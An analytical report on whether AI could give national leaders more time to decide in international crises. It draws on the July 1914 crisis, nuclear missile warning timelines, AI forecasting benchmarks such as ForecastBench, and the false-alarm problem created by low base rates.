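# Whether AI Could Give Leaders More Time to Decide in a Crisis

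## How much time leaders have in a crisis, and where it goes

An international crisis is a confrontation in which governments think that war may be close and that they have limited time to prevent it or prepare for it. Leaders rely on a chain of steps to respond. Sensors and intelligence services detect a threat, analysts work out what it is, aides bring the right people together, and armed forces carry out the leaders' orders. Over the past decade, several militaries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in parts of this chain, mostly to sort intelligence, find patterns in sensor data or recommend a course of action. Writers on international security disagree about whether this will give leaders more time to decide or less.

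People who expect AI to leave leaders less time often cite 1914. By then railways could carry mass armies to a frontier far faster than before, and the historian Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, describes what many scholars think followed. A state that mobilized late risked losing, so each had a reason to mobilize first. The plans ran on rigid timetables that officers could hardly halt or change once the trains were moving, and one country's mobilization forced the next. Diplomacy had only whatever time remained. Gavin was writing in 2017 about cyber weapons, and he does not himself believe that railways caused the war, but the argument is easy to apply to AI. If one side can plan and strike in a fraction of the old time, the other has to match that pace or lose, and neither can risk stopping to talk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a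 race for advanced AI would speed up the automation of warfare and reduce the time for crisis decisions, perhaps until states hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that shorter decision times make errors of judgment more likely and weaken the hotline call, one of the few tools leaders have for calming a crisis directly.

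The opposing position is that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Leaders now spend much of their time finding out what is happening, and software can speed up that work. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that a model can recognize patterns faster than a person and analyze data more comprehensively. She sees a use for AI in checking that states keep to arms treaties, and also in early warning, where better systems could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. But she warns that an early-warning system might also report an attack that is not happening. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more skeptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he lists much the same benefits but judges that the risks of much faster nuclear timelines,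 or of less human involvement, probably outweigh them.

Both camps accept that AI processes information quickly, but they disagree about who or what gets the time it saves. The example of 1914 does not settle the matter, because people draw different lessons from it. In a talk reported by the trade publication Breaking Defense, Lieutenant General Michael Groen also began with 1914, but he worried about armies that plan too slowly. He feared that against an opponent with AI, they would be like lancers charging machine guns. An officer who reasons this way will want to use any time saved to act sooner.

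### From weeks to seconds

The July Crisis, which led to the First World War, lasted 37 days. It began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. For more than three weeks the public saw little. *July Crisis 1914*, an article by the historian Annika Mombauer in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes what governments did in private. Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support on 5 July. Ministers in Vienna settled the text of an ultimatum to Serbia on 14 July, but held it back until the French president had finished a state visit to Russia and sailed, so that the two allies could not confer in person. The Austrian envoy delivered it in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July, with a deadline of 48 hours.

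Serbia accepted almost everything, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway. Even then the pace was slow by later standards. More than 36 hours after the deadline, nobody had declared war or fired a shot, according to *The month that changed the world*, Martel's (2014) day-by-day history of the crisis. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. On 30 July, Martel writes, the Tsar first resisted his generals over the telephone, then gave way to his foreign minister at a 3 p.m. meeting, and the decree for Russian general mobilization went out at 5 p.m. Germany answered on 31 July with a 12-hour ultimatum, which its ambassador presented at 11 p.m., giving Russia until noon the next day to stand down. That evening, according to Martel, the Tsar told the ambassador that for technical reasons he could no longer stop the mobilization. Germany gave France 18 hours to say whether it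 would stay neutral. Germany was at war with Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war that day.

A nuclear missile leaves leaders much less time. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the flight time of a land-based intercontinental missile between Russia and the United States at under 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is a conventional figure, and the actual time varies with distance. In The Independent's *Donald Trump would have '10 minutes to react'*, two analysts estimated that a North Korean missile would take from under 30 minutes to reach Seattle to as much as 39 to reach New York and Washington. Seoul would have far less time. Even the shortest ultimatum of July 1914, Germany's 12-hour one, lasted 24 times as long as a 30-minute flight.

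In machine-speed interaction, automated systems respond to each other in seconds or less, which is shorter than a missile's flight and too fast for people to intervene. Rodriguez, interviewing the defense analyst Paul Scharre, discusses the fear of a "flash war" that escalates out of control like a stock-market flash crash. Lindsay (2023) scorned such talk, writing that war at machine speed was ten years off and always would be. Leaders have no time to decide at this speed, so the question of how they use their time does not arise.

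Shanahan observes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate even over using nuclear weapons, and that only some scenarios force a decision within minutes. A single confrontation may involve both, with weeks of tension followed by a radar warning that leaves only minutes to decide.

### What is left after everything else

The simple formula below expresses the problem as a subtraction to keep the argument clear. It was devised for this report rather than taken from the strategic literature, and its categories are rough.

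deliberation time = crisis window − detection − assessment and convening − execution

The crisis window runs from the first detectable sign of a threat to the last moment when a useful response is possible. Part of it goes to detection, which is the time sensors and their operators need to register the threat and pass on a usable report. Assessment and convening is the time needed to work out what the report means and connect the people who must decide. Execution is the time between an order and its effect. The rest of the window is deliberation time, in which leaders can think, consult and negotiate.

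Serbia's 48 hours in 1914 show how the time left for deciding can shrink even in a slower-moving crisis. When the ultimatum arrived, the prime minister and other ministers were away campaigning for an election. The Russian chargé d'affaires in Belgrade reported in a telegram, available in the online library Project Rastko, that the government had recalled them and expected them at 10 the next morning. If they arrived on time, convening alone took 16 hours, a third of the total. The Russian foreign minister asked Germany to help extend the deadline, but Germany refused, according to the Oxford University Press blog.

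In the missile case, the time to decide has a hard limit because of launch on warning, a plan or option to launch nuclear weapons after an attack is detected and before it lands. The American version is called launch under attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), US doctrine during the Cold War held that deterring a Soviet attack required the ability to retaliate even against a massive strike with little warning. Missiles in silos are tempting targets, so a country has to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive.

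Published figures exist for some of the terms. A US infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Brown and Lewis give two minutes for the launch process of an American land-based missile and twelve for one on a submarine. Their publisher, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), concludes that at most 18 to 28 minutes remain for warning, assessment and decision together. The two-minute figure may be too low, because a missile that has only just left its silo is not yet safe. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1975 report by the research organization RAND that put the time from a president's decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes.

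Estimates of the president's own share of the time differ by a factor of three or more. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts allow less than 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The estimates probably differ partly because the larger one includes time to absorb the information and review the options, while Lewis counts only the time to weigh the options after others have established that the attack is real.

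With round numbers in the same general range, the subtraction gives the results below. All figures are illustrative and in minutes.

| Case | Crisis window | Detection | Assessment and convening | Execution | Deliberation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| AI halves assessment and convening | 30 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Faster weapons then cut the window | 20 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

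Leaders deliberate in whatever time is left after the other steps, so small changes elsewhere have large effects on deliberation time. Saving five minutes of analysis raises it by about 70 percent. If the window then shrinks by ten minutes, leaders have less time to deliberate than they did originally. A state can speed up its own analysts, but the length of the window depends largely on its rival's weapons. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both be right about the same technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for both views, saying that AI may improve detection and analysis while some automation shortens the time for verification and political judgment.

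The third row has a Cold War precedent. Soviet submarines could fire at American missile fields from much closer than Russia, which left less time to respond. The National Security Archive quotes a 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command suggesting that the best military answer was a doctrine of firing on warning, which meant deciding faster.

The subtraction treats the steps as sequential, but a president may start weighing options while analysts are still arguing about the radar tracks. It also counts every minute equally, though a minute with a confirmed report is more useful than a minute with a doubtful one.

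### Four different ways to gain time

People who say that AI will "buy time" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say AI could give leaders more time may mean a longer window for deciding. Tactical warning gives minutes of notice that an attack appears to be under way, while strategic warning gives days to months of notice that a rival may be preparing to use force. Strategic warning could come much earlier than it does now, but tactical warning hardly could, since satellites already see a missile about a minute after launch and no sensor can see it before. In July 1914, Austria delivered its ultimatum nine days after the meeting that settled it. Mombauer writes that the other powers had heard rumors but were surprised by how harsh the terms were. If they had known the text on 14 July, the day of the meeting, they would have had eleven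 days to respond instead of two. Historians dispute whether they would have used the extra days to keep the peace.

Faster processing shortens the steps inside the decision window but doesn't lengthen the window itself. The usual tool is a decision-support system, software that gives assessments, predictions or recommendations to the person who makes the decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish this from automated self-defense, in which a machine chooses a response and carries it out, for example against a cyber attack. With decision support, a human stays in the loop, meaning no action follows unless a person orders it. That requirement doesn't determine how many minutes the person has or how critically they read the screen. Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A leader who simply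 approves a recommendation gains no deliberation time, however many minutes are left.

AI might also reduce the number of false crises. If a system caught a sensor fault before the alarm reached the president, leaders would face the 30-minute problem less often, though they would have no more time in a real crisis. The benefit could be substantial, since the United States has received false warnings of nuclear attack several times, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI might also reduce misperception more broadly, meaning mistaken beliefs about a rival's capabilities, actions or intentions. Misperception contributes to inadvertent escalation, which results from an accident or from a deliberate act whose effect on the rival nobody foresaw. But a system that raised false alarms of its own, as Messmer fears, would increase both false crises and misperception.

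Finally, the pressure on leaders depends on what they lose by waiting, as well as on how much time they have. In 1914 German leaders had days to decide, far longer than a missile attack would allow, but they still felt hurried because their war plan depended on mobilizing faster than France and Russia. Strategists call the gain from attacking first rather than being attacked first a first-strike advantage. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other is about to strike. Submarines help to provide this stability. A country whose missiles are hidden at sea can wait to find out whether an apparent attack is real and still retaliate, so it matters little that a submarine takes twelve minutes to launch. AI could undo this stability even if leaders had as much time as before. Shanahan argues that if a rival's software could reliably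 find submerged submarines and mobile launchers, a state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first.

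## Would more time or better information have prevented war in 1914?

The leaders of July 1914 had weeks to decide, while a president facing missiles would have minutes, and they still went to war. If more time or better intelligence can keep the peace, we should be able to name someone in 1914 who would have acted differently with an extra week or a fact he lacked. A few people would have, but several others who mattered just as much would not.

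### What the railway analogy claims

The analogy usually refers to the race to mobilize once a crisis has begun, but Gavin describes a second version that plays out over years. Germany's plan to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia relied on its lead in mobilizing. France and Russia were working to catch up, and Russia planned a large expansion of its railways, so German leaders expected to lose that lead. On this view, a government that thinks war is certain would rather fight while it still has the advantage. An extra week of diplomacy might ease the race to mobilize, but it would not stop a lead from shrinking over several years.

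Gavin doubts that either version of the railway argument explains the war. In the decade before 1914, diplomacy had brought Europe's powers through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars. He instead blames political rivalries, including German ambition, French hopes of recovering Alsace and Lorraine, Austrian fear of Serbian nationalism and Russian designs on the declining Ottoman Empire. He also complains that many political scientists still base the analogy on accounts that historians have since contested.

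This is a good argument against railways as the main cause, but a weaker one against them as a contributing cause, since a condition present in several peaceful crises can still help turn the next one into a war. Gavin grants that new military technology made leaders more willing to gamble. He is also struck by how far governments' ability to assess, share and deliberate on intelligence lagged behind the railways. Rivals had no standing forum to meet in, allies knew little of each other's plans, and soldiers and civilians in the same government often planned separately. Gavin thinks better institutions might have stopped the escalation even if the rivalries had remained. This is close to the optimists' case about AI, except that his remedy is a forum for talks and regular sharing of plans.

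He also thinks railways are a poor analogy for cyber weapons. Anyone could count a rival's track and see its trains heading for the border, whereas a government can hide its software's capabilities until it uses them. Much military AI is likely to be similarly easy to hide.

### Two readings of July 1914

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the leaders of 1914 lost control of events. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blames a mistaken belief among soldiers and civilians across Europe that attackers had the advantage in war. On his account, machine guns, barbed wire, better rifles and railways had given the advantage to defenders, so the danger lay in what people believed about the technology. The belief gave each side a reason to mobilize first, and a reason to conceal its plans and grievances to avoid provoking the other side into moving. Van Evera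 cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who described how two governments can alarm each other in this way. Van Evera adds that under these conditions threats draw faster and stronger reactions and governments become more secretive, which leaves diplomats with less information when they need more.

Better information might not have corrected the belief, because much of the evidence against it was already available. The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown what entrenched defenders could do. Yet the French general Ferdinand Foch even claimed to prove mathematically that better guns favored the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if every man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores that the defenders are in trenches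 and the attackers are in the open. Foch did not lack data, and he would probably have used more of it in the same calculation.

In the second reading, leaders knew roughly what they were doing. Herwig argues in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately, as a move in a competition they thought they understood, though nobody expected the results. Lieber (2007) directly contradicts Van Evera in *The New History of World War I*, holding that German leaders neither misjudged modern war nor lost control of events, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. The German historian Fritz Fischer held an older version of this view. Van Evera's lecture notes, *Origins of World War I, Part II*, summarize Fischer's school as holding that Germany wanted the war, caused it, or both.

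An intermediate possibility is that leaders did not want a general war but knowingly risked one. *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), a written roundtable of three historians and a political scientist, includes most of these views. The historian John Röhl thinks German leaders carried out a careful plan that rested on a disastrous miscalculation. The historian Thomas Otte thinks they had no plan and calls their diplomacy reckless. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, saw a war confined to the Balkans as desirable, a war against France and Russia as tolerable, and a war that included Britain as the worst outcome.

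Historians may never be able to settle the matter from the surviving papers. According to Röhl, somebody destroyed thirty volumes of the diary that Bethmann's assistant kept between 1911 and 1914, and all of Bethmann's own papers are missing. Levy's ranking is still the most useful account for this report, because it explains how a man willing to risk war could change his mind after learning a single fact.

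### If Germany had known that Britain would fight

That fact was Britain's position. The best evidence that it mattered comes from an earlier crisis. In November 1912 Germany was ready to back Austria-Hungary in a war over Serbia, even if Russia joined. On 3 December the German ambassador in London reported a warning that Britain was unlikely to stay out of a general war that began this way. Five days later the Kaiser met his generals and admirals. Röhl argues that they backed away from war because of the British warning, and that Austria-Hungary then dropped its plan to attack Serbia. Otte considers the meeting less important. Bethmann was not there and dismissed it as the Kaiser playing at war, and no systematic preparation for war followed.

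Something similar happened in July 1914, but later in the crisis. On the evening of 29 July, Bethmann learned from his ambassador in London that Britain would fight if Germany went to war with France. He then sent a series of telegrams pressing Austria-Hungary to accept a compromise he had been undermining, in which its troops would occupy Belgrade and stop there, and even hinted that Germany might abandon its ally. Levy treats this as a genuine reversal. It came too late, because Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia the day before and the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging the Austrians on.

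So Bethmann would probably have acted differently if Britain had given an unmistakable warning at the start of July, and perhaps the Kaiser would have too. Since Austria-Hungary would not have gone to war without German support, that might have been enough to prevent war. This is the strongest of the 1914 counterfactuals, but it has serious problems.

First, Moltke wanted war even though he correctly expected Britain to enter it. In May 1914 he complained that the Kaiser, Bethmann and others still thought Britain would stay out.

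Warnings were also reaching Berlin, but Bethmann and his foreign secretary toned down the ambassador's dispatches. Röhl says they did this because they knew the prospect of British intervention was the Kaiser's weak spot. Better intelligence would have had to pass through the same two men.

For most of the crisis, the British government had also not decided whether to fight, so no amount of analysis in Berlin could have revealed its decision. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was not confident that he could persuade the cabinet to go to war, and French and Russian leaders were unsure of Britain as well. Grey also had to consider Russia's reaction to a plain warning to Germany. Such a warning might have restrained Germany, but it would have been a promise to Russia and might have encouraged it. Russian ministers already seem to have drawn confidence from what they took to be British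 support.

Even a successful warning might only have postponed the war. After the December 1912 meeting, Germany enlarged its army and continued widening the Kiel canal so that its biggest battleships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. The eighteen months of peace that followed were a real gain, but on Röhl's account German leaders used them to prepare for war.

### If each side had known the other's military preparations

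Russia had the most to gain from better intelligence about its rival's army. The Austrian war plan did not allow an invasion of Serbia before 12 August, two weeks after the declaration of war, and every division that Austria-Hungary sent south left it less able to resist Russia. These two facts meant that Russia could have waited without losing much. Levy argues that Russian leaders recognized neither, and that there would have been slightly more opportunity for negotiation if they had.

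Tsar Nicholas II is the person most likely to have waited. On 29 July he withdrew an order for general mobilization after a message from the Kaiser. He gave way the next day, after his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, spent almost an hour persuading him that war had become inevitable. A reliable report that the Austrians could not move for two weeks would have given the Tsar a good answer to Sazonov.

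The effect on Germany might have been the opposite. Russia began secret preparations for war on 25 and 26 July. The Kaiser learned of them from the Tsar on 30 July and angrily refused to mediate any further. If German intelligence had fully informed him on 26 July, he might have protested while Russia could still stop easily, or he might equally have lost his temper four days earlier. The evidence doesn't show which he would have done, and Levy notes that the preparations created pressure in Germany to act first.

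Leaders could also know that an army was mobilizing without knowing what the mobilization meant. In 1912 and 1913 governments had called up part of their forces to signal how much they cared about an issue, and then sent the men home. The historian William Mulligan writes that Russian planners saw even general mobilization as an escalation short of war. The German plan, however, required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège, with its forts and railway lines, on the third day of mobilization, so Germany could not mobilize without invading a neutral country. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that a partial Russian mobilization left room for peace but that a general one meant war.

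Sazonov must have known something of this. The British ambassador told him on 25 July that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once, and Gavin calls the German plan an open secret. Sazonov either disbelieved the warning or accepted the risk. More intelligence might have helped only if he disbelieved it.

His own signals were just as hard to read, because he kept changing his mind. He used violent language to the German ambassador and then chatted amiably with the Austrian one. Both ambassadors reported accurately on him, but Otte writes that they compared notes and remained convinced until the very end that Russia would stay out.

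### If the talks had lasted another week

By 29 July the Kaiser and Grey had separately arrived at much the same compromise, in which Austria-Hungary would hold Belgrade as a guarantee while the other powers obtained satisfaction from Serbia. The historian Luigi Albertini thought an agreement like this would probably have followed if Russia had waited longer to mobilize. Maurice de Bunsen, the former British ambassador in Vienna, wrote in September 1914 that a few days' delay would in all probability have saved Europe from the war.

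An extra week could also have produced evidence about the plot. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had armed the assassins, but Austrian investigators had not traced the plot to the head of that service, and Vienna had not sent Russia the file it did have. Sazonov believed that Austria-Hungary was using the murder as an excuse to crush an innocent country. The historian Dominic Lieven thinks Sazonov might have been more willing to compromise if he had known the truth. A week of talks might have led to a joint inquiry, although Serbia's prime minister had good reason to fear what Austrian police might find in Belgrade.

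But Austria-Hungary's leaders did not want the extra week, and they acted to avoid it. As early as 7 July, according to Röhl, Vienna ordered its envoy in Belgrade to break off relations whatever Serbia replied. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, declared war on 28 July over the objections of his chief of staff. Levy thinks he did so to prevent Germany from changing its mind. When Britain proposed a conference, Berlin passed the idea on to Vienna but made clear that it was doing so for appearances. Austrian war plans also did not include the limited occupation of Belgrade that the compromise called for.

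Delay may also have done harm. Otte suggests that if Austria-Hungary had launched a quick, limited strike on Serbia while Europe was still shocked by the murder, the other powers would have stayed out. The Romanian prime minister made much the same point on 24 July. Instead, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send its ultimatum, and much of the sympathy had gone by then. This is speculation, and even a successful quick strike would have meant a small war. But it counts against assuming that a slower crisis is always safer.

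Grey's handling of the crisis is a harder case, because he sincerely wanted peace and trusted in talks. In 1912 and 1913 he had chaired a conference of ambassadors in London during the Balkan wars, and he came to believe it had kept the great powers at peace. When the next Balkan crisis came, he recognized the danger early but did very little for more than three weeks. He did not tell the cabinet until 24 July, and he spent the weekend of 25 July in the country. He later said that a conference could have started work within a day, but in 1912 the powers had needed three weeks just to agree to hold one. But a wider war had been avoided in those years largely because Russia was willing to back down, and by 1914 British diplomats were reporting that Russia had become more resolute.

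The terms of Grey's proposal made matters worse. On 26 July he asked the powers to suspend "active military operations" while they talked, which left them free to mobilize. Each day of talks helped Russia, whose army was slow to assemble, and hurt Germany, whose plan depended on speed. On 25 July Grey himself had told the Russian ambassador that Germany would have thrown away its advantage of time if it talked for a few days and then refused to agree. He did not propose that all the powers stop military preparations too until 31 July, after Russia had ordered general mobilization.

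Not everyone accepts this criticism. Mombauer considers Grey peripheral to the crisis and doubts that his diplomacy affected the outcome. Otte thinks the plan of 26 July could have worked if Germany had pressed Austria-Hungary, but he too says it depended on all sides suspending all military activity. If one army can assemble during a pause while another loses its lead, the second army's government has a reason to end the pause.

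### News by telegraph

The telegraph, the fast information technology of the day, allowed governments to change course quickly. Bethmann used it to reverse German policy in a single night. The Kaiser and the Tsar also telegraphed each other directly, which Otte considers a genuine attempt to contain the conflict, though it came too late.

The telegraph was of little use until someone judged the news to be urgent. On 14 July the British representative in Budapest wrote that Austria-Hungary would go to any lengths for revenge on Serbia. His dispatch reached London on 21 July. A report from Belgrade, with a Serbian official's warning that an Austrian attack would lead to a European war, left on 18 July and arrived on 23 July, the day of the ultimatum. Both dispatches had evidently gone by courier. Telegrams could have carried the warnings within hours, so London lost most of a week while there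 was still time to spare.

In the last days of July, so many peace proposals were circulating at once that they competed with each other, which annoyed officials in the Foreign Office. Röhl describes a message from the Kaiser to the British king and the Tsar, sent on the night of 30 July, that somehow never arrived. Grey told Parliament a few days later that events had moved so rapidly that it was difficult to describe what had happened.

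The telegraph also made shorter deadlines possible. Germany could hardly have given Russia 12 hours to answer if its ambassador had needed two days to receive his instructions and report the reply. As messages arrived sooner, governments were expected to answer sooner, so diplomats lost some of the time the telegraph had saved.

### Which crises extra time can help

On 29 July, Bethmann and the Tsar were each moving toward war partly because of what they believed about another government, and each drew back when he received a message that changed his view of the situation. Extra time is most useful to leaders like these, who are mistaken about a fact and would prefer peace if they knew it. It also helps if the fact already exists, as the Austrian timetable did and the British cabinet's decision did not, and if both sides can wait without losing their defenses. A false report of a missile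 attack meets all but the last of these conditions better than July 1914 did, because the missiles have either been launched or not and neither government wants the war.

A leader who gets better information must also be able to act on it. By 28 July the Kaiser had read Serbia's reply and decided that there was no longer any reason for war, but his war minister told him that he no longer controlled the matter.

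If a government wants war, or prefers it to any settlement the other side could accept, more time mostly helps it prepare. Vienna used the first weeks of July to agree on demands that Serbia would refuse. German leaders believed the Social Democrats would support the war only if Russia mobilized first. In December 1912, an admiral who had attended the Kaiser's meeting complained in his diary that Moltke had missed the obvious next step, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war "with right on our side."

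## Earlier warning that a crisis is coming

Strategic warning is meant to recover lost time, such as the nine days for which Austria-Hungary held back its ultimatum in July 1914. One extra day of notice gives leaders far more time to decide than anyone could save by reading a radar screen faster.

### How a warning reaches a leader

Warning of a crisis starts with collecting information. Satellites photograph bases and rail yards, listening stations intercept messages, and analysts gather open sources such as news reports and social media. AI can translate and sort far more of this material than people can read. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) add less obvious sources, such as data from dating apps, which can show where troops are moving. But AI cannot analyze data that was never collected, and Balakrishnan and her colleagues think British and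 American agencies may gather none in some regions where a conflict could spread. An adversary may also hide or falsify information.

Change-detection software compares a new image with older ones of the same place and marks what differs, such as tents in a field that used to be empty or trucks missing from a garrison. It can do this around the clock, at bases no analyst has time to watch. It fails when nobody has recorded what normal activity looks like, or when preparations for an attack look the same as an exercise.

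Forecasting turns these signs into an estimate of what will happen. Some models score the risk of instability in a whole country, and their makers claim they can forecast up to two years ahead. Policymakers often already know what these models show, for example that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Models that predict where an event will happen usually forecast a week ahead or less, so warning time tends to shrink as predictions become specific enough to act on. A forecast also cannot reveal a decision that a leader has not yet made, which was the problem with Britain's position in 1914.

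Finally, an analyst has to believe the result and a leader has to act on it. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that a very early warning may persuade policymakers that the matter can wait. If so, they will waste the extra weeks, and the crisis will feel as short as it would have without the warning.

### What the advocates claimed and conceded

Balakrishnan and her colleagues wrote their report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They argue that AI could give leaders more time to head off a crisis or prepare for it. They see the most promise in tracking signs of rising risk and working out what might follow in the hours after a shock. They compare this to fighting forest fires, where an agency can map the dry wood and predict a fire's path without knowing when someone will strike a match.

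They also acknowledge that, as of April 2025, they had found no system that could reliably predict where conflict would break out. Wars are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and governments have recorded them inconsistently. The actions of individuals are even harder to predict, and no model would have singled out the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Some of the experts they interviewed doubted that AI would ever predict a war years ahead or identify the moment one would start.

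Their remedy is a large program in three phases. Governments would first collect and standardize data on conflicts, then build separate models whose results analysts could compare, and eventually build a single simulation. They roughly estimate that the second phase would need 1,200 to 1,300 staff and $240 million to $460 million a year. They add that the models in this phase would not have to be accurate as long as they made analysts think. That may be a sensible way to begin, but a leader could not rely on such a model for warning.

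The report offers little evidence of past success. One of its examples is Rhombus Power, an American company that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces a similar claim to Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company. According to the magazine, the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure means little without a list of the questions, because some predictions, such as that no war will start on a given day, are almost always right.

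### How well AI now forecasts world events

AI forecasting has improved a great deal since that report. The best-known test is ForecastBench, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems for the probability of future events and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

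In April 2026, superforecasters scored about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets and the best AI scored 0.059, where lower is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the best of them, from a company called Cassi AI, was 0.41, so the data gave almost no reason to think that it differed from superforecasters, though this doesn't prove that they are equal.

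*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the result. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Many of the questions also have little to do with geopolitics. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it may have copied them. Copying would be useless for strategic warning, because a public price can't give a government information before everyone else has it.

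Other contests show a similar trend to ForecastBench. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the site's seasonal cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The two contests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but AI is probably now close to the best human forecasters on general questions about world events, and it works much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. An agency could therefore watch hundreds of minor disputes that it now ignores.

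Leaders also need to know what will happen if they act, for example whether a rival will back down if they send ships. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers expect gradual improvement but do not yet have a good way to measure it.

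Tests limited to armed conflict have produced much poorer results, though with older models. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two language models from 2024 whether deaths in a country would rise at least 30 percent above their recent level in the next 30 days. She scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real events caught. Across 660 cases in 22 countries, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.374 and GPT-4o scored 0.333. A rule that always predicts escalation would also have scored 0.333. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the countries with the most news coverage, so it missed the war that began in Israel in October 2023.

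A simple statistical model that used eleven facts about recent violence, including death counts, scored 0.402. The comparison is unfair, because the language models had only a country's name and a date. But when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168.

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, got better results from Llama by having it identify why it was uncertain and then apply a matching remedy, such as comparing conflicting sources. Across 310 cases in five countries, its F1 score rose from 0.278 to 0.379, and the share of escalations it caught rose from 39 to 68 percent. These figures imply that about 26 percent of its warnings were right, which is only slightly better than chance because 21 percent of the cases escalated.

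Conflict is also easiest to predict in countries that have recently had fighting, where a warning is least useful. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) found that almost 90 percent of outbreaks come within two years of earlier fighting in the same country. In a country that has been at peace for ten years, the risk of an outbreak is about 0.2 percent a month. Mueller and Rauh could forecast some outbreaks in such countries with the help of four million newspaper articles. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2019) had less success with two decades of detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia. Its models identified the places that were always violent but predicted new outbreaks poorly. Most of this research concerns violence inside countries. Wars between states are rarer, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

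### Why most alarms would be false

Rarity causes trouble even for a very good system. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 disputes and 10 of them end in an attack. Its system catches 90 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other cases. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms will be right:

share of alarms that are right = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

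The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. The last row uses figures for civil wars from *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (Mueller and Rauh, 2016), and the other rows use illustrative figures.

| Case | Share that end in attack or war | Share of those caught | False alarms among the rest | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Rarer attacks | 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 3% |
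| Far fewer false alarms | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 50% |
| Civil war, one year ahead | 2% | 90% | 20% | 8% |

In the civil war case, a government would receive about 12 warnings for each war that broke out. Mueller and Rauh think this helps explain why governments so often wait until fighting has started. Officials have limited attention, and they are less likely to waste it on a country already at war.

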